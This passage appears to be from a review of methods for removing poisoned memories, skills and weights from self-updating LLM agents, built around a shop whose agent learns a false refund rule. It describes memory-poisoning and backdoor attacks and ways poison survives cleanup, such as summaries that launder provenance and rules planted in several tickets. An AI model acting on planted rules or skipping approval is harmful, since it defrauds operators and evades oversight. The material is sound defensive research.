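$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda T^2\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{random}}).$$

The first term measures the model's errors on data it should keep. The second measures how far its answers to the forgotten questions, $p_\theta$, are from those of a randomly initialised model, $p_{\text{random}}$. The setting $\lambda$ controls the balance between them, and $T$ smooths the probabilities.

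The tests used a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. The table shows the results after a request to forget 100 exam questions. The last column scores how hard it is to tell which questions the model was trained on, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Version | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on unseen questions | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.727 |
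| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.758 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.834 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.895 |

Treating both gave the best privacy score, but the lower accuracy on forgotten questions is not clearly a success. The repaired model answered 73% of them correctly, while a model that had never seen them would presumably score close to the 91% that the original model achieved on unseen questions. This loss may be acceptable when the goal is to remove private facts. But a shop that has removed a false refund rule needs an agent that asks for approval, and random answers about refunds would be a new fault.

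In a separate test, the agent stored questions, used them, and then received a deletion request followed by more queries. Retrieval of the deleted items fell from 100% to zero. The evidence for backflow is weaker, since Wang and colleagues support it with a diagnostic case study and their main results don't measure how often it happens. They also didn't test poison. Saleh and colleagues, who kept the weights fixed in AfterDeleteBench, list SBU among closely related work that had not yet appeared in peer-reviewed proceedings.

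Deleted poison could also return through an agent's tools, for example if the agent rereads the attacker's page. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, AUBench, that also checks whether an agent can reacquire deleted knowledge through its tools.

### Agents that keep training themselves

In the *Malice in Agentland* experiments, a developer chose when to train and what data to use. An agent that updates its own weights in deployment learns through the same kind of weight changes, so there is good reason to expect that poisoned trajectories could give it a backdoor too. The number of poisoned samples needed may differ, because a hundred samples in one training run could have a different effect from the same hundred spread over fifty small updates with ordinary work in between.

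Evidence about cleaning a self-updating agent is much weaker, because the repair has to survive whatever the agent learns next. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested models that had unlearned certain facts so thoroughly that they answered none of the test questions correctly. After further training on 1,000 examples from a general instruction dataset, most of the models recovered some of the facts. The experiments concerned knowledge, not backdoors, but a self-updating agent would routinely go through this kind of training. Chen and colleagues, whose survey includes agents that change their own weights, found little evidence on whether repairs last once the agent resumes adapting.

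Reverting to a clean checkpoint avoids hidden remnants in the weights, but a self-updating agent would soon start learning again from whatever is in its stores. If the poisoned skill is still there, the agent will produce new trajectories that skip approval, and the next update could train that behavior back in. The operator therefore has to stop automatic training before the clean-up and keep it off until the memory, the skill library and the training queue are clean.

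## Removing everything derived from a poisoned record

Before starting a clean-up, the operator has to realise that stored content is causing the harm. An agent with a poisoned memory behaves much like an agent with a badly trained model. If the operator retrains the model and leaves the memory alone, the new model will read the same poisoned entry.

### Finding the entry that causes the harm

In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied this mistake in three agents that write business reports from a shared memory. They planted one document, styled as company policy, which led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the rules prohibit. They then used three automated methods to look for the cause of 64 of the resulting failures. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed half to the model and half to the memory, and the third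 classified all of them as ambiguous. The paper's abstract mentions only the first result.

The paper opens with an illustration in which a company repeatedly retrains its model but the violation keeps coming back. The violation need not return, because a retrained model might learn to distrust such documents. Ahad and colleagues also write that 31 organisations are in this loop, but in their introduction they describe the 31 as companies that Microsoft found poisoning the memories of AI assistants.

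One remedy is to hide entries one at a time and see whether the violation stops. The software first runs the agents several times to confirm the violation. It then hides the entry that the agents retrieve most often, runs them again, and takes a majority vote on whether the violation persists. If it does, the software restores the entry and hides the next one. The first entry whose removal ends the violation is the likely cause.

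The test was run on 25 attack scenarios, built from eight planted documents, and on 14 harmless ones. In one attack scenario the violation didn't recur, so there was nothing to trace. The test found the planted document in 21 of the other 24 and raised no false alarms. With only 14 harmless scenarios, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 23%.

The test is also a small deletion experiment, which most studies of retrieved memories lacked. Removing one record ended the harm in 21 of 24 cases. In the other three, a model kept writing patient identifiers after the removal. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in earlier reports, which the agents save to memory. Those reports may have acted as derived items, but the same model sometimes wrote identifiers without any attack, so the cause is uncertain.

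Hiding one entry at a time fails if two entries can each cause the harm alone, because hiding one leaves the other in place. Testing pairs is slow, since a memory of 90 entries has 4,005 of them. An operator could instead hide large groups, such as everything from one outside source, and then narrow the search. In the refund example, the test might identify the digest or a skill before the false rule. The operator would then have to trace that item back to its sources and find everything else those sources produced.

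### Following the links in the refund example

Cascading deletion treats the agent's stores as a graph. Each item is a point, and an arrow runs from one item to another if the agent used the first to make the second. The affected set is everything the operator can reach by following arrows from the bad items $F$:

$$C(F) = \text{Reach}(F).$$

Suppose the shop's software recorded every arrow, and the agent has been busy since the fraud:

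- The ticket produced the false rule, which is one entry in memory.
- The digest combines the false rule with two correct entries. One requires a photo of damaged goods, and the other sends refunds back to the original card.
- The false rule led to the unapproved refund, and the log of that task produced the refund skill.
- The agent later used the refund skill as a template for an exchange skill, which also skips the manager.

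The table shows what the shop gains and loses as it removes more.

| What the shop removes | Where the poison remains | Useful material lost |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket | Memory entry, log, digest, both skills | None |
| The ticket and the memory entry | Log, digest, both skills | None |
| Those two and the log | Digest, both skills | The evidence of how the fraud happened |
| Everything the arrows reach | Nowhere in the agent | The digest's two correct statements and the sound steps in both skills |
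| Everything stored since the ticket arrived | Nowhere in the agent | All of the above and everything else the agent has learned since |

The shop can avoid the loss in the third row by keeping a copy of the log where the agent can't read it. The losses in the fourth row are partly temporary. The two correct entries were not derived from the false rule, so they stay in memory, and the summariser can make a new digest from them. The shop can also rebuild the skills if it has clean logs of other refunds and exchanges, but none of the removals in the table recovers the money.

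Cleanup has to remove the original poisoned record as well as the items made from it. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) blocked agents from recalling stored instructions, and three of the models rebuilt the attacker's instruction from the source documents. Attacks on those three models still succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

Saleh and colleagues stopped all recovery of deleted secrets by removing and rebuilding linked summaries, but the summaries in their test came directly from the records. The ticket's false rule led to the refund, then to the log, the refund skill and finally the exchange skill, and the software has to get each of these four links right.

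### Withdrawing items before repairing them

An agent that keeps working may use a poisoned skill before the shop has finished repairing it. MemoRepair, a method from Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), therefore first takes all affected items out of service. It then rebuilds what it can from unaffected sources, tests each new version, and returns an item to service only if the items it depends on have also passed. The exchange skill would have to wait for a sound refund skill, unless the shop rebuilt the exchange skill from exchange logs alone.

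Zhao and colleagues simulated deletions, corrections and changes of software on logs from agents that use tools and keep long-term memories. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in service. With complete links, MemoRepair left none, though that follows from its design, and simply removing the affected set gives the same zero. The experiment is more informative about what the method can save. These are the results after deletions:

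| Policy | Repairable items returned, tool logs | Repairable items returned, long-term memories | Relative cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole affected set | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Attempt every repair | 24.6% | 5.5% | 1.00 |
| MemoRepair | 22.4% | 5.1% | 0.61–0.62 |

MemoRepair saves resources by skipping repairs that would use a lot of them for little benefit. But even attempting every repair restored less than a quarter of the items the software had classed as repairable. Many needed the deleted source as an input. The paper also scores the effect on tasks, but it calculates this score from the items each task is missing, so the score doesn't show whether an agent could still do its work.

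Tests run before an item returns to service catch only the faults they check for. A format check alone passed 88.6% of the outdated items and a check on sample tasks alone passed 29.8%, but the two together passed none. A refund skill without an approval step could well pass both, because its format is correct and it completes refunds. The shop would need a test that fails whenever a large refund goes through without a manager's approval.

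In a test with a fine-tuned model, Zhao and colleagues also compared repairing the weights with repairing the store. After they repaired only the weights, 83.4% of later actions still used outdated information from the store. After they withdrew only the stored items, that figure fell to zero, but the weights still held nearly all of what the model had learned from the deleted data.

### Different repairs for beliefs, summaries and payments

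Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, borrow a rule from databases: recording a statement is different from accepting it as true. New entries stay provisional until they pass checks on their source, their dates and any conflict with existing entries. The software holds back irreversible actions while a provisional entry is outstanding. If an accepted entry later turns out to be wrong, the repair depends on the type of each item derived from it:

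- The software revokes other beliefs permanently.
- It quarantines summaries, user profiles, index entries and shared copies until someone rebuilds them from the remaining sources.
- It marks reversible actions for compensation, such as cancelling a booking.
- It logs irreversible actions as leaked.

In the shop example, MemTX would revoke the false rule, quarantine the digest and log the refund as leaked, so that a person could try to recover the money. It only logs "compensation" and doesn't carry out the cancellation itself. It also has no type for skills, which are the hardest items to clean here.

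Li and colleagues tested the system on 90 scripted cases, including false tool results and outdated entries that overwrite corrections. It made every required retraction with four of the five models and 96% of them with the fifth. Systems with no repair mechanism scored 83%, but only 15 of the 90 cases test cascading retractions, and a system that failed all 15 and received full marks on the other 75 would also score 83%. On cascading retractions, the gap may therefore be close to 100% versus 0%.

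In 24 further episodes about refunds, agents using MemTX never took an irreversible action on a wrong value. With the eight alternatives, they did so in 3 to 12 episodes, depending on the system and model. This result covers the whole design, including the checks that keep false entries from being accepted, so it doesn't measure the clean-up alone. Revoking every derived item scored as well as sorting the repairs by type, although it left no record of which actions someone still had to reverse.

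### Keeping facts that have other support

Deleting everything downstream can be wasteful. If three customers' tickets each mention that a courier has stopped delivering on Saturdays, deleting one ticket gives no reason to forget the fact. Biringa, Yannul and colleagues (2026), in *Stashbird*, keep a list $P(r)$ of the conversation episodes that support each stored relation $r$. When someone deletes episode $d$, the software updates the list,

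$$P(r) \leftarrow P(r) \setminus \{d\},$$

and removes the relation only if the list is now empty. It also withdraws any affected summary from search until a new one is ready. The system passed its designers' checks in all 263 deletions they tried, with the model's earlier decisions about what to extract held fixed.

An attacker could exploit this by filing the false refund rule in three tickets. Stashbird would treat the second and third as further support for the same relation, so the rule would stay in use after the shop deleted the first. If the agent repeated the rule to a customer, that conversation might count as a fourth supporting record, even though it came from the poison. Biringa and colleagues did not design Stashbird as a defence against attackers, and keeping a relation that other records still support is sensible for ordinary deletions.

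A safer version would ignore support derived from a deleted item. It would also count independent senders instead of episodes, though an attacker with several accounts could get around this, as they could with the similar defence against PoisonedEvolution. The shop could also decide that customer tickets can never establish a refund policy, however many there are.

### Limiting what derived items may do

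The methods above all start after someone has found the poison. Two others restrict derived items as soon as the agent writes them, so an undiscovered false rule can still appear in the agent's context, but the agent can't use it to justify a payment.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs each memory entry and records which retrieved entries influenced it, with a weight for the strength of each influence. An entry counts as untrusted if a chain of influences, each with a weight of at least a threshold $\tau$, connects it to outside content. The software then refuses sensitive actions that rely on that entry, but the agent can still use it to answer questions.

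The choice of threshold is delicate. In one of their tests, the weight of the $k$-th link in a chain was

$$w_k = 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,k-1},$$

so the fifth link had a weight of about 0.22. Any threshold above that would break the chain and let the last entry pass as trusted. Ouyang and Hou recommend no more than 0.10 for chains of this length. A low threshold has its own cost, because even slight contact with outside text can then make a useful entry untrusted.

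MemLineage stopped every attack in tests of three kinds of memory poisoning, whereas signatures alone stopped only one kind. A summary of a hostile page carries the agent's own valid signature, so checking who wrote it doesn't catch it. These tests followed a fixed script with no live model. In a separate test with a model set up to be vulnerable, all six banking attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it.

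*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses labels instead of weights. The software labels each entry by the channel it arrived through, and anything made from untrusted content inherits the untrusted label, however harmless the new wording is. If an important value in an action, such as the account to pay, comes from an untrusted entry, the action needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or a new approval from the user. The user's approval works once and only for that exact action.

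This handles the three planted tickets because combining three untrusted sources doesn't produce a trusted one. In tests on eight models, attacks that disguised the origin of a memory succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against Louck's. A proof covers every state of a small formal model with three memory slots and two sessions, and Louck gives a partly manual argument for larger ones.

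All of this depends on correct labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's output still gets a trusted label. According to *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), labelling by origin also doesn't detect when the software replays, reorders or omits a user's own messages.

The refund fraud might also be a difficult case. The gate checks where important values came from, but the false rule removes the approval step rather than supplying an account number or amount. The refund could go through unless the shop defines "approval not required" as a value that the gate must check. Neither method repairs the agent's memory, so the false rule stays there and can still lead the agent to give customers wrong answers about the refund policy.

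### When the links are missing

The main objection to cascading deletion is that the software can't follow a link nobody recorded. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of missing links by deleting some at random before a repair. The last column below, a rough comparison not taken from the paper, shows the share of items that would be missed if each one depended on an unbroken chain of 20 links, $1-(1-p)^{20}$, where $p$ is the share of links lost.

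| Links lost | Affected items still in service | Missed with a chain of 20 links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |

A single missing link is so damaging because it hides everything after it in the chain. In practice, links probably tend to go missing where a model rewrites content in its own words, which is also where poison becomes hardest to recognise. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes summaries that drop the malicious wording and the origin of a statement but keep the part that triggers the action. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the summaries, attacks succeeded in 93.3% of synthetic cases.

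Links can also disappear because a system doesn't save them. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES, an existing defence that keeps its trust labels only while a session is running. The labels were gone in the next session in 101 of 110 tests, and the attack then succeeded every time. Their own defence saves the labels with the entries and blocked 107 of the 110 attacks, but they acknowledge that a summary could still include content from the planted document without its label.

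An agent may also fail to report its sources. In a harder set of MemTX cases, agents copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method failed all of these cases with every model. GPT-5.5, for example, copied the content without declaring its source, so MemTX had no link to check. These cases concern privacy, but an agent could copy a false refund rule in the same way.

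The software could record the links itself, without asking the model, by linking each new item to everything in the context when the model wrote it. This would catch nearly all influence through the context, including influence that the model didn't notice, but it would also link items that merely appeared in the context together. If the agent retrieves 50 entries for each task, one bad entry could soon be linked to most of the store, and cascading deletion would remove nearly everything. Louck accepts similar imprecision for tools, whose output inherits the lowest trust level of anything passed to them, but this is easier to accept when the result is a restriction on payments than when it is a deletion.

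### Restoring a snapshot or rebuilding from trusted records

If the links are too incomplete to follow, the shop can restore a snapshot, which is a saved copy of all the agent's stores from before the ticket arrived. As with reverting a model to an earlier checkpoint, the shop has to work out when the first poison arrived and give up everything the agent learned after the snapshot. The restored agent also has no record of the refunds it has paid since then, so it might pay some of them twice unless the payment system keeps its own record.

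Ding and colleagues list rollback itself as a possible attack surface. For example, an attacker who could trigger a restore might erase a security rule the agent had learned the week before.

The other fallback is to discard every summary and skill and make new ones from trusted records. This keeps more of the agent's recent learning than restoring a snapshot does, but someone has to decide which records to trust, since the extractor could learn the same habit again from logs of the poisoned period. The shop also needs to have kept the original records, which its privacy rules may not allow. During the rebuild, the shop could move the old skills into a quarantine like the one proposed against EvoMal.

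Rebuilding can also introduce new errors. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could correctly rework stored conclusions after the underlying records or definitions changed. One example is a list of a person's important contacts, worked out from their calendar. Four open-weight models got at most 25% of the changed conclusions of this type right, while fixed rules applied to the same records got at least 91%. A stronger Claude model came close to the fixed rules when it could see every relevant record. So a shop that rebuilds its digest with a weak model could remove one false rule and accidentally add several others. It should copy rules such as the 50-euro limit directly from the written policy where it can.

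For weights, the equivalent of a full rebuild is retraining on the remaining data. In the MemoRepair tests, retraining took 8.4 times as much computing time as the approximate method that Zhao and colleagues chose. It also gave the best results, with 92.5% of the retrained models passing the final checks, compared with 84.9% for the approximate method.

### Which methods faced actual poison

| Method | What the tests used | What the method did about it |
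|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual removal | Planted policy documents | Removed one entry at a time |
| MemLineage | Scripted memory poisoning and six banking attacks | Blocked the action, left the entry |
| Louck's origin labels | Direct and disguised memory poisoning | Blocked the action, left the entry |
| MemTX | Scripted errors, including false tool results | Retracted entries and derived items |
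| MemoRepair | Ordinary deletions, corrections and software changes | Withdrew and rebuilt derived items |
| Stashbird | Ordinary deletions and updates | Removed unsupported facts, withdrew summaries |

The tests with real attacks mostly measured whether a defence blocked an action, while the tests of repair mostly used ordinary data changes. MemTX comes closest to combining the two, because some of its cases start with a false tool result and end with a retraction. However, its scripts don't include an attacker who knows how the repair works and writes the poison to avoid leaving a link, and none of its derived items is a skill. The SkillJack and EvoMal experiments produced libraries full of poisoned skills, but nobody then traced those skills from their sources, removed them and measured what the agent did next.
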